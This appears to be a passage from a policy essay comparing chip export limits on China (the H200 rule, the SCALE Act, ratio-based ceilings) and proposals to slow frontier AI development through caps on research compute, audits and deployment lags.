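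In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. If "several" means five to ten, they had 50,000 to 100,000 chips, or 6 to 12 percent of CNAS's 850,000. Small numbers also arrived through intermediaries. Chinese companies clearly wanted more, since the price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to over 6 million yuan.

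On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips.

This figure is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. If Nvidia had sold them all that quarter, they would have cost only $4,000 each. Kessler's testimony suggests that few of the chips arrived before mid-July. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of them as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.

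Kress gave no reason for the halt, though the unsold chips in Hong Kong would be reason enough. Nvidia was also under political pressure at home. Its China sales faced closer scrutiny after chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy came to light, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026). ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November and that Nvidia reinstated him the same month.

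Even if the stockpile estimate is right, total shipments were below 850,000, so China's import policy has limited its H200 purchases more than the American ratio has. Germany in 1935 treated its 35 percent as an entitlement and planned a fleet to match, whereas China has left most of its allowance unused, although its companies want the chips. German shipyards could reach the limit without British help, but China would have to buy its allowance from American companies under licences that Washington could withdraw. This has given Chinese officials a reason to reserve part of the market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

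## Chip export limits tied to Chinese capacity

The H200 rule limits exports relative to American purchases. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wants the limits to depend instead on what China has and can make itself. He has proposed limits on the performance of exported chips and on China's total compute. Congress hasn't voted on either.

### From a limited lead to the largest possible one

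Before 2022, American officials generally tried to keep the United States one or two generations ahead of China in important technologies. In 2018, according to AI Frontiers, the first Trump administration cut Chinese chipmakers off from only the newest manufacturing equipment and restricted a few companies it considered threats. When limits are set relative to the American frontier, China gets better technology whenever American companies improve theirs, regardless of what Chinese factories can make.

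The Biden administration gave up that approach in 2022. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The administration set a fixed limit on the performance of exported chips and later lowered it. Even without the later cuts, a fixed limit lets the lead grow because American chips keep improving.

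Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, from July 2025, contrasts this "freeze-in-place" policy with a "sliding scale", under which the US would allow exports of better chips as China's own chips improved. The traditional argument for a sliding scale is foreign availability, the idea that a country gains little by refusing to sell what buyers can already get elsewhere.

The second Trump administration partly returned to the earlier approach. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of Nvidia's H20 by calling it the company's "fourth-best" chip, and officials were reportedly planning to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. But American chips are so far ahead that even older ones outperform China's. In April 2026, the H200 had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip. Huawei expects its chips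 to improve more slowly than Nvidia's, so a constant lag behind Nvidia would let China buy chips that increasingly outperform its own.

### Moolenaar's two limits

In August 2025 Moolenaar proposed a different reference point in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Under his "rolling technical threshold", American companies could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best chip it made at commercial scale. The Commerce Department would compare chips on four measures it already used: total processing performance, performance density, the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. The intelligence agencies would supply the Chinese figures in a yearly assessment.

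Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware without helping them much. He argued that exporting chips even moderately better than China's own would undermine American AI laboratories and cloud companies.

Moolenaar also warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", because a limit on each chip doesn't restrict how many China can buy. His second limit would hold China's total compute to 10 percent of America's, counting the chips China makes and those it imports.

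If U is the American stock and C is China's, the rule allows exports of U/10 − C. With stocks of 100 and 11, China's ceiling is 10, so American companies can't sell it anything. If the stocks grow to 200 and 14, the ceiling rises to 20 and the companies can sell 6.

Chips that China makes itself count toward the same limit. Suppose China buys the 6, which brings it to 20, and the American stock then doubles to 400, which raises China's limit to 40. If Chinese factories have added 6 chips, American companies can sell 14, and if they have added 12, American companies can sell 8. China ends up with 40 in both cases. But if its factories have added 25, China has 45 without importing anything. Export controls can therefore enforce the limit only while Chinese production is too small to exceed it.

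Moolenaar wrote that the gap between the two countries should be "overwhelming and ever-widening". In the example, the absolute gap under a 10 percent ceiling grows from 180 to 360, but the ratio stays at ten to one.

### The SCALE Act

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill, H.R. 8306. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026) would limit an exported chip to 110 percent of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip, replacing the proposal's "marginal improvement" standard.

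This means 10 percent better. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, instead reported that companies could sell chips "up to 110% more powerful" than China's, which would mean 210 percent of Chinese performance. The H200 has about 132 percent of the 910C's processing power and 150 percent of its memory bandwidth, so it exceeds the limit in the bill but would fall well within the one MeriTalk reported.

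To qualify, a Chinese chip must be in sustained production, at a volume that could meet at least a quarter of yearly demand for AI hardware in China and the other countries the bill covers, such as Russia and Iran. It must also be made in Chinese factories, so a Huawei design that a foreign company manufactures doesn't count. If no chip qualifies, officials must deny every application. The limit can't fall from one year to the next unless the commerce secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific threat requires it.

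The bill also tightens the limit on total hardware to half the share in Moolenaar's letter. Officials would presume denial of any licence that took the AI hardware available to the covered countries above 5 percent of the hardware in the United States. Staying under that limit requires an American lead of at least 20 to 1. Published estimates put the current lead at 12 to 1 or less, so the presumption would probably apply to every sale from the start. The 110 percent limit would rarely matter until the American stock had roughly doubled relative to China's.

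Exporters would also have to meet the 50 percent condition from the H200 rule. That condition would work poorly with the 110 percent limit, because few American customers now want chips close to the Chinese level. Most of the allowance would probably come from chips they bought years ago.

The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents the bill as a way for American companies to keep competing "where it is safe to do so", but for now the bill would come close to a ban. The bill also states that it doesn't direct officials to approve any sale, so China couldn't claim its percentage as an entitlement, as Germany did in 1935.

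The House referred the bill to its foreign affairs and intelligence committees. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. Without a vote, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Choosing a ratio

Two days before Moolenaar introduced his bill, AI Frontiers published a looser version of the same idea. Under that version, American companies could sell chips that matched the latest widely available from Chinese makers, as long as the United States kept a lead of perhaps 8 or 9 to 1 in total compute. It was meant to allow significant exports without giving China the large boost that the H200 rule might.

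The table shows what each proposal would allow if the United States had 10 million H100-equivalents and led by 12 to 1 or by 9 to 1.

| Proposal | Best chip China could buy | Ceiling on China's total | Exports allowed at 12 to 1 | Exports allowed at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar's letter | Marginally better than its own | 1 million | 170,000 | None |
| SCALE Act | 110% of its own | 500,000 | None | None |
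| AI Frontiers, 9 to 1 | Equal to its own | 1.1 million | 280,000 | None |
| AI Frontiers, 8 to 1 | Equal to its own | 1.25 million | 420,000 | 140,000 |

None of these ratios is based on a calculation of how large a lead the United States needs. AI Frontiers sets its ratio slightly below the present one so that companies have something to sell. Moolenaar's 10 to 1 falls within estimates of the present ratio, so it would roughly preserve the existing balance. The SCALE Act's stated policy is to stop any adversary from approaching parity with the United States, but a ceiling of 20 or 30 percent would also do that.

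### Estimating the present ratio

AI Frontiers put the American lead at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1 in April 2026. Parrack used 9 to 1 in October. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States had roughly seven times China's capacity. The estimates may not count the same things, so the differences don't necessarily mean that China was catching up.

Analysts usually estimate China's computing capacity by taking the chips already installed there, adding domestic production, legal imports and smuggled chips, and subtracting those that have worn out. They then convert the total into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows Epoch AI in dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's. Like TPP, this conversion leaves out memory, and it also ignores the connections between chips.

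China's own chip output is small by American standards. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower.

Smuggling is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an April 2026 report that found smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 was about a third of China's stock, which implies a total of about 2 million. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the main American cloud providers account for about 16 million, which would give the United States a lead of about 8 to 1. If the rest of China's stock stays the same, the low smuggling estimate raises the lead to almost 10 to 1 and the high one cuts it to 5.4 to 1. A 10 to 1 rule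 would block exports under all three estimates. An 8 to 1 rule would allow them under the low estimate, block them under the high one and be right at its limit under the median.

One way to look for smuggling is to compare customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This method can't detect chips that neither country recorded.

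Chip lifetimes probably matter less for the American total than for China's. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. When a stock triples every year, chips more than two years old make up at most a ninth of it, so a mistake about when those chips wear out has little effect on the estimated total. Export controls have probably made China's stock grow more slowly, which would leave it with a larger share of old chips.

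ChinaTalk published a second analysis that starts from demand, estimating how much computing Chinese users need and working back to the number of chips. The result depends heavily on the share of the national chip stock in use at any moment. The analysis assumes 20 percent, within a range of 10 to 30 percent, and a change of one percentage point moves the result by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. The same amount of work requires three times as many chips if 10 percent are in use as it does if 30 percent are.

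Satellite images help in estimating the computing power of the largest sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Images can support a limit on the size of individual sites, but they are less useful for counting chips spread across many small ones.

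### Chips that Chinese companies rent

The ratio also depends on whether chips rented by Chinese companies count towards China's total. Moolenaar's letter counts only the chips China makes and the chips companies sell into China. A Chinese company could therefore rent a million chips in Malaysia without changing the total, although Moolenaar did want remote access to follow the same performance limit as sales. The SCALE Act does count rented chips.

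Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how many chips Chinese customers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, where the upper figure is the most that could be available after American laboratories take their share. Even the lower figure would reduce an 8-to-1 American lead to about 6-to-1.

In November 2026 the US government restricted these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under US arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for significant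 computing power as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one.

The rule treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese even if its chips never enter China. By the same logic, a count of Chinese compute should include the chips that Chinese companies own or rent abroad, and perhaps exclude those that foreign companies use inside China.

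Counting is harder because the rule doesn't cover commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social networks show people. The bureau doesn't consider these systems an equal threat, but their chips may also be able to train AI models. The operator needs a licence to switch them to training, though an outside analyst would have trouble telling when that happened.

The rule sets no limit on total rentals, and officials will consider applications case by case. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The applications could give Washington its first good figures on rented compute, which it would need for a ratio limit.

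Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, shows how much rentals and smuggling could affect the ratio. It compares compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, under two possible American policies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
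| Strict limits on rentals and smuggling, and no H200 licences | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

With compute counted this way, a 10 to 1 rule would block all chip sales under the first policy. Under the second policy, it would allow some sales in 2027, because officials would have cut off China's other sources. A government that used the ratio to set exports would then undo part of what its enforcement had achieved. By 2030 the result would depend mostly on Chinese factories, which an export limit doesn't control.

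### What an error does to the allowance

Permitted exports are the difference between two much larger numbers, so a modest error in either number can cause a large error in the allowance. In the example with stocks of 200 and 14, the allowance is 6. If officials overestimate China's stock by 20 percent, they allow only 3.2, and if they underestimate it by 20 percent, they allow 8.8. Either way, the allowance is off by 47 percent.

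The dispute over Huawei's output in 2025 is much larger than that. If all its chips were 910Cs, each worth about three-quarters of an H100, the Trump administration's estimate of 200,000 chips would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents, and SemiAnalysis's estimate of 800,000 would be about 600,000. With an American stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, a 10 percent rule would set China's ceiling at 1 million, so the gap between the two estimates would be about 45 percent of the ceiling. If officials used the low estimate and the high one was right, they could approve 450,000 H100-equivalents too many, and American companies would have to install another 4.5 million to restore the ratio.

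The estimates differ partly because they count different chips. In 2025 Rhodium Group reported that forecasts of 700,000 or more included chips with parts that Huawei had obtained from TSMC in Taiwan through front companies, while the lower estimate covered what Huawei could make within China. Both figures could be correct under the SCALE Act, which would use them for different purposes. The lower figure would be used to determine whether a Chinese chip qualified for the performance limit, since the bill excludes chips from foreign factories, and the higher one would count towards the total, which includes all hardware in China wherever it came from.

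The figure used for Huawei's production could decide whether China could buy any American chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. If yearly demand were 2 million chips, a Chinese model would qualify only if at least 500,000 were made. If Huawei made 800,000 of its chip, the chip would qualify, and American companies could apply to sell chips up to 10 percent better. If it made 200,000, no Chinese chip would qualify, and officials would have to refuse every sale.

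AI Frontiers doubts that American spy agencies are well suited to producing these estimates, and points out that a yearly update would let a mistake affect a whole year of orders. The chips would keep working for years after anyone corrected the figure. DeepSeek's 2025 models, for example, probably relied in part on chips that reached China before the United States tightened its controls in 2023. AI Frontiers suggests deciding in advance whether selling too many chips or too few would be worse, and choosing a stricter ratio if the answer is too many.

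### Who gains from growth and better Chinese chips

Under Moolenaar's 10 percent ceiling, China would gain one chip for every ten that American companies install. That is less than the 35 percent allowed to Germany in 1935 or the 50 percent that the H200 rule allows for a single product. The United States would keep most of the benefit of its own growth, so the ceiling would give it little reason to slow down.

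The ceiling could still rise quickly. If the American stock started at 10 million and tripled each year, as the world's stock did in 2025, China's ceiling would rise from 1 million to 9 million in two years, nearly the size of the original American stock.

Each chip China makes would replace one that American chipmakers could have sold under the total, so they would gain from weak Chinese production as well as from growth at home. Rhodium Group expects that a company in Nvidia's position would want Washington to keep restricting the equipment that Chinese chip factories need.

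The performance limit rewards Chinese progress. If the best Chinese chip improves from 100 to 150 on some measure, the best American chip that China can buy improves from 110 to 165. Rhodium Group argues that a sliding scale gives Beijing another reason to support its chipmakers, since their progress forces Washington to relax its restrictions. This effect may be small, because China already has strong reasons to want better chips. But Huawei's progress still helps Chinese companies that would rather buy from Nvidia, because it lets them buy better Nvidia chips.

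The volume test makes manipulation harder, because China can't gain access to better American chips by building a few impressive prototypes. However, it conflicts with the SCALE Act's aim of crowding out Chinese chipmakers with American hardware. If American companies won so much of the market that no Chinese chip model could supply a quarter of demand, officials would have to stop the sales. The bill's rule that the limit can't normally fall might prevent this, but the clause requiring denial contains no such exception.

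The two limits also give China conflicting reasons to mislead. China would benefit under the performance limit if it seemed to make better chips in large volumes, and under the total limit if it seemed to own few chips. American chipmakers would want officials to believe the same things. The SCALE Act would require Commerce to publish its performance measures, so companies and governments would know which estimates to dispute.

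### Would China accept dependence?

Supporters of selling chips to China think its dependence on American technology is worth some increase in its compute. Lutnick said the purpose of allowing the H20 was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, mature software that is much easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, and every sale leaves Huawei with less revenue and fewer users. Moolenaar, who wants much tighter limits, agrees that Chinese developers depend on American chips, and he expected them to have no good alternative for the foreseeable future. His letter cites a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei chips.

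Rhodium Group thinks this argument might have worked before October 2022, but the controls since then have convinced Beijing not to rely on its main rival. Chinese companies have to consider that Washington could cut them off again. Huawei is reportedly working on software that would run CUDA programs on its own chips, which would let customers leave Nvidia without rewriting their programs. Huawei used a similar strategy with phones, keeping its HarmonyOS system compatible with Android apps until it was ready to drop Android in 2024. Beijing can also intervene directly. Energy efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred new H20 installations, whether or not officials enforced them.

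Those who favour selling reply that restrictions would speed up China's effort even more. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no stopping the pace of domestic innovation", and he and his allies argue that tightening controls means giving up both the revenue and the chance to keep China dependent.

China's response to the H200 supports Rhodium's prediction about the government. Officials kept most of the chips out of the mainland, and the limited purchases they reportedly considered were for training models, where Chinese chips are weakest. The government seems to want American chips only until Chinese ones are good enough. Such sales would earn money for American companies but give Washington less leverage each year as Huawei improved.

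## Limits on the share of a company's own compute

An AI company can count its own chips, while American officials can only estimate how many China has. Two proposals from the AI Futures Project base limits on a company's own total. In the newer one, from November 2026, Larsen and Dean want companies to regularly publish figures on how they use their compute, and an independent auditor to check those figures. Capabilities research could then use no more than a set share of the company's compute, such as 15 percent.

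### Logging, classification and audit

The first step is a database of every job that runs on a company's chips. Each entry would show who started the job, what type of chip it ran on and how many GPU-hours it used (the number of chips times the hours they ran). Entries for research jobs would include their code and data. For jobs that run a finished model, Larsen and Dean want the entry to identify the model and include the transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. The database would also link related jobs, so that an auditor could see which AI agent had launched an experiment.

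The company would then convert its GPU-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. Any work that makes models stronger would count as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. That includes experiments on algorithms, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running existing models to help with any of this. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define the boundary precisely. They think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute it has assigned to another category.

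One proposal is a public disclosure every two weeks of the share of compute in each category, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company hadn't classified as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. This sample would expose large misclassified projects more reliably than small ones. A project that used a tenth of the total compute of the projects being sampled would have about a 96 percent chance of appearing, while one that used a hundredth would have about a 26 percent chance.

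Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect liability to lead chief executives and boards to check the numbers themselves.

Lifland says the auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is doing what the company says, and that the company has no other compute. Almost every other pacing rule would need the same checks, because a company could break any of them on chips the auditor didn't know about. The disclosures would therefore be useful even if governments chose a different limit.

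Both parts can fail. Executives might lie, or employees might mislead them. A company might also rely on outside firms' computing or describe capabilities research as something else, and Larsen and Dean think these last two problems could arise without any intent to deceive. They hope to achieve a 6 percent error with stricter auditing. If that means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 percent on capabilities could be using 21 percent.

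### An example company

Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts towards capabilities, so the share of the company's compute spent on capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. The delay estimate assumes a stricter cap of 15 percent.

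Real companies' spending suggests the starting point is plausible. According to figures Gan collected, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. These are shares of money rather than chips, and they include some safety work.

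Customers could probably use the extra capacity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Anthropic has said that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. But it has warned investors that leased or specialised equipment may become unsuitable if its needs change, so a company might not be able to switch all its research chips to serving customers at once.

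### How a cut in compute slows research

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate a one-year delay, assuming a 15 percent cap starts in January 2027. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

The delay depends on how much research slows when it has less compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The pace of software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. If labour stays the same and C falls from 64 to 15 percent of a company's compute, progress slows to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52 percent, of its former pace.

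AI agents run on chips, so a cap could also reduce labour. If agents did all the research and the cut reduced their work in the same proportion, the pace would fall to 15/64, or 23 percent. The more a company automates its research, the more a compute cap should slow it.

Gan's model makes it possible to turn a slower pace into a delay. In that model, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of research compute, and it also rises as models improve. If a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, a cut in its research share lengthens Gan's 18-month full-speed development period to

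T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/m) months

where m is the square root of the new share divided by the old one. With shares of 15 and 64 percent, m is 0.48 and T is about 27 months, a delay of nine months. If compute didn't grow, the same cut would cause a delay of about 19 months.

Nine months is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year, but it isn't independent confirmation. Gan took the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, which published Larsen and Dean's proposal, and the square root is an assumption.

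Tadepalli offers some evidence that compute matters this much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this expansion reduces AI's share to less than half. If that is right, a limit on research compute would restrict one of the main causes of the acceleration. However, the study of past algorithmic improvements discussed earlier found that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

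### Sixteen months to recover

Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents and triples its stock every year. The table compares the compute it can use for capabilities with no limit, with a 15 percent cap, and with a fixed cap equal to the 15 percent cap's starting level.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| Capabilities, no limit (64%) | 640,000 | 1.92 million | 5.76 million |
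| Capabilities, 15% cap | 150,000 | 450,000 | 1.35 million |
| Capabilities, fixed cap | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |

Under the 15 percent cap, capabilities compute returns to 640,000 after ln(64/15)/ln 3 years, or about 16 months. If auditing errors let the company use 21 percent, the return takes about 12 months.

Recovery would take less than 13 months at fourfold annual growth, the rate Epoch AI recently estimated for OpenAI. Anthropic's compute spending grew about that fast between mid-2025 and mid-2026, according to Gan. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* had earlier put OpenAI's rate at about 2.2-fold a year, at which recovery would take 22 months. It also predicted that growth would slow, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it.

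The cap reduces capabilities compute once and then lets it grow as fast as before. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. A constant share should therefore delay progress by some months without permanently slowing it. To hold capabilities compute at 150,000, the company in the table would have to cut its share from 15 percent to 5 percent after one year and to 1.7 percent after two.

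### A fixed cap on research compute

A fixed cap would have that effect automatically. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard limit on the research compute each company may use in a year, with a progressive tax on amounts just below it. A separate cap on each training run would be a backstop against companies that disguised their research as something else, since a large run is harder to disguise than many small experiments. The essay doesn't propose capping only training runs because final runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one laboratory in one year.

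The drawback is an overhang, the essay's term for the growing gap between what companies are allowed to do and what they could do. If the government lifted the fixed cap in the table after two years, capabilities compute could jump from 150,000 to 5.76 million, a 38-fold increase. Lifting the 15 percent cap would allow only a 4.3-fold increase. A larger overhang also makes cheating more rewarding and brings the forbidden level of capability within reach of more companies. The essay therefore favours limits that governments can raise gradually, with a higher limit for companies whose safety plans regulators have approved.

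A share cap still creates an overhang, though a smaller one, because the company keeps buying chips that it could later use for research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, which would pause software progress while computing power piled up.

A fixed cap stops only companies large enough to reach it, so smaller rivals can catch up. A share cap cuts capabilities research by similar proportions at companies that start with similar shares. The essay acknowledges that a fixed cap on each company would invite companies to split up and claim several allowances. A share cap would instead give them a reason to merge. If the company in the table merged with a business that used 4 million chips to serve customers, 15 percent of their combined stock would be 750,000 chips, enough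 for more capabilities research than the original company did before the cap.

### Does a share cap reward buying chips?

A company at the cap needs 5.7 more chips for other purposes for every chip it adds to capabilities research. The company in the example needed only about 0.6 before the cap. If the other chips earned nothing, capabilities research would become several times more expensive, and the company would probably buy fewer chips.

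But customers pay for those chips. As long as serving customers is profitable, the company can buy 6.7 chips, earn money from 5.7 and use the other one for research. The strong demand that Sevilla describes suggests that this could work for some time. The cap would also raise revenue by moving chips to customers, and the company could spend that revenue on more chips. If its compute then grew fourfold a year instead of threefold, capabilities compute would recover about three months sooner.

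Investors might instead provide less money. Many of them presumably pay for chips because they expect much stronger models, which the cap would delay. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger, but the cap does not limit a company's total compute.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and 25 percent to safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capabilities. If its total compute tripled each year, a company that had devoted 64 percent to capabilities would need about 28 months to regain its old level of capabilities compute. The AI Futures Project assumed, though, that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent would, which would raise the effective share to 10 percent and shorten the recovery to about 20 months.

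The August version relies on publication so that auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. A company that used its safety allowance to make models stronger would fund the work alone but share the results with its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety research less useful, because companies might keep their best code out of it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules seemed to be working.

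The customer minimum also has a loophole, because a company could learn from what its customers do. The August proposal would forbid companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside. The November version is less strict and counts the compute used to produce such data as capabilities research.

A minimum share of compute for safety research still leaves open whether to take that compute from customers or from capabilities research. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers sacrifices less if they can use all the compute that capabilities research no longer needs once the most advanced model is finished. But if a laboratory uses more than 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, cutting that research sacrifices less for the same reduction in risk. Anthropic's 2026 accounts attribute at least 73 percent of its compute to uses other than serving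 paying customers, which suggests cutting research. However, that figure includes free users, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

### Most of the extra time comes early

The AI Futures Project criticises its own percentages because, with a constant share, companies spend most of the extra time at fairly low levels of capability. It would rather slow development later, when a mistake is more dangerous and stronger AI can help with safety research and governance.

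Gan's formulas show why this happens. Cutting the share from 64 to 15 percent slows research at the start of the 18-month period to 48 percent of its pace without the cut. As the company approaches the most advanced level, research runs at 82 percent of the pace it would have had at that level without the cut. The delayed company gets there later, when it has many more chips, so the same percentage limit restricts it much less.

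If the share fell as models improved, more of the delay would come in the later stage. The August proposal allows for this, because the government would measure capabilities and adjust the minimums. The government could use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private tests that companies couldn't train for.

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and the government might require the existential risk to stay below 1 percent a month. A company that caught its model misbehaving would then have a reason to withdraw it, whereas a compute cap wouldn't require it to. The AI Futures Project concedes that nobody can prove such an estimate right or wrong. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government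 could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A cap on the share of compute applies to every company equally and is harder to manipulate.

### Limits tied to a company's earlier models

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for models used in AI research would allow faster progress than the minimum shares at first, and slower progress later. The delay would slow research a lot if AI sharply accelerates it, but only a little otherwise. The AI Futures Project thinks this might make the rule acceptable to people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion. The public would probably also be able to use new models before the company's own researchers, which would give society more time to respond.

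The nine months begin when a model finishes training, so companies would gain by finishing models sooner and more often. Dates are easy to log, but auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Lifland points out that they would also have to make sure a company wasn't getting around the rule by using a competitor's newer model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a shorter wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company finished a new model every three months, its researchers would be about one model behind under Amodei's rule and three behind under the nine-month rule.

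Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge share caps to be about as good as deployment lags, or slightly better. They think combining the two would be best, since a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect in the long run. They consider the choice so close that advocates should support whichever is politically easier.

Companies have already used their own past models as a reference, but only to decide when to run tests. They measured the increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Under safety policies from 2023, Anthropic was to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase and OpenAI after every twofold increase. Google DeepMind set its interval at sixfold in 2024. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows about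 13-fold, and a fourfold trigger requires a test roughly every six months. Faster growth requires more frequent tests, but these policies don't limit how fast a company can increase its compute if it passes them.

### Waiting for evidence, and the politics of pacing

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes limits that would apply only if research automation became dangerous. The government would first identify the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, new applications or safety work. The think tank expects that under this policy AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

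The think tank prefers this approach because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest that capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. People who disagree about how fast automated research will go might still agree on what to do if it passed a certain point. The think tank's 23 recommendations are therefore mostly preparations, such as more money for the government's AI testing centre and a data centre built to show that outsiders can verify how its chips are used.

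The Institute for Progress itself raises the problem of timing, asking how long policymakers would have to decide if progress remained exponential. Lifland calls a rule of this kind conditional pacing and a constant cap unconditional pacing. A conditional rule imposes no limit if the danger never appears, but it depends on someone noticing the danger and acting quickly. Both kinds of rule need a way to verify how companies use their compute, which takes time to build.

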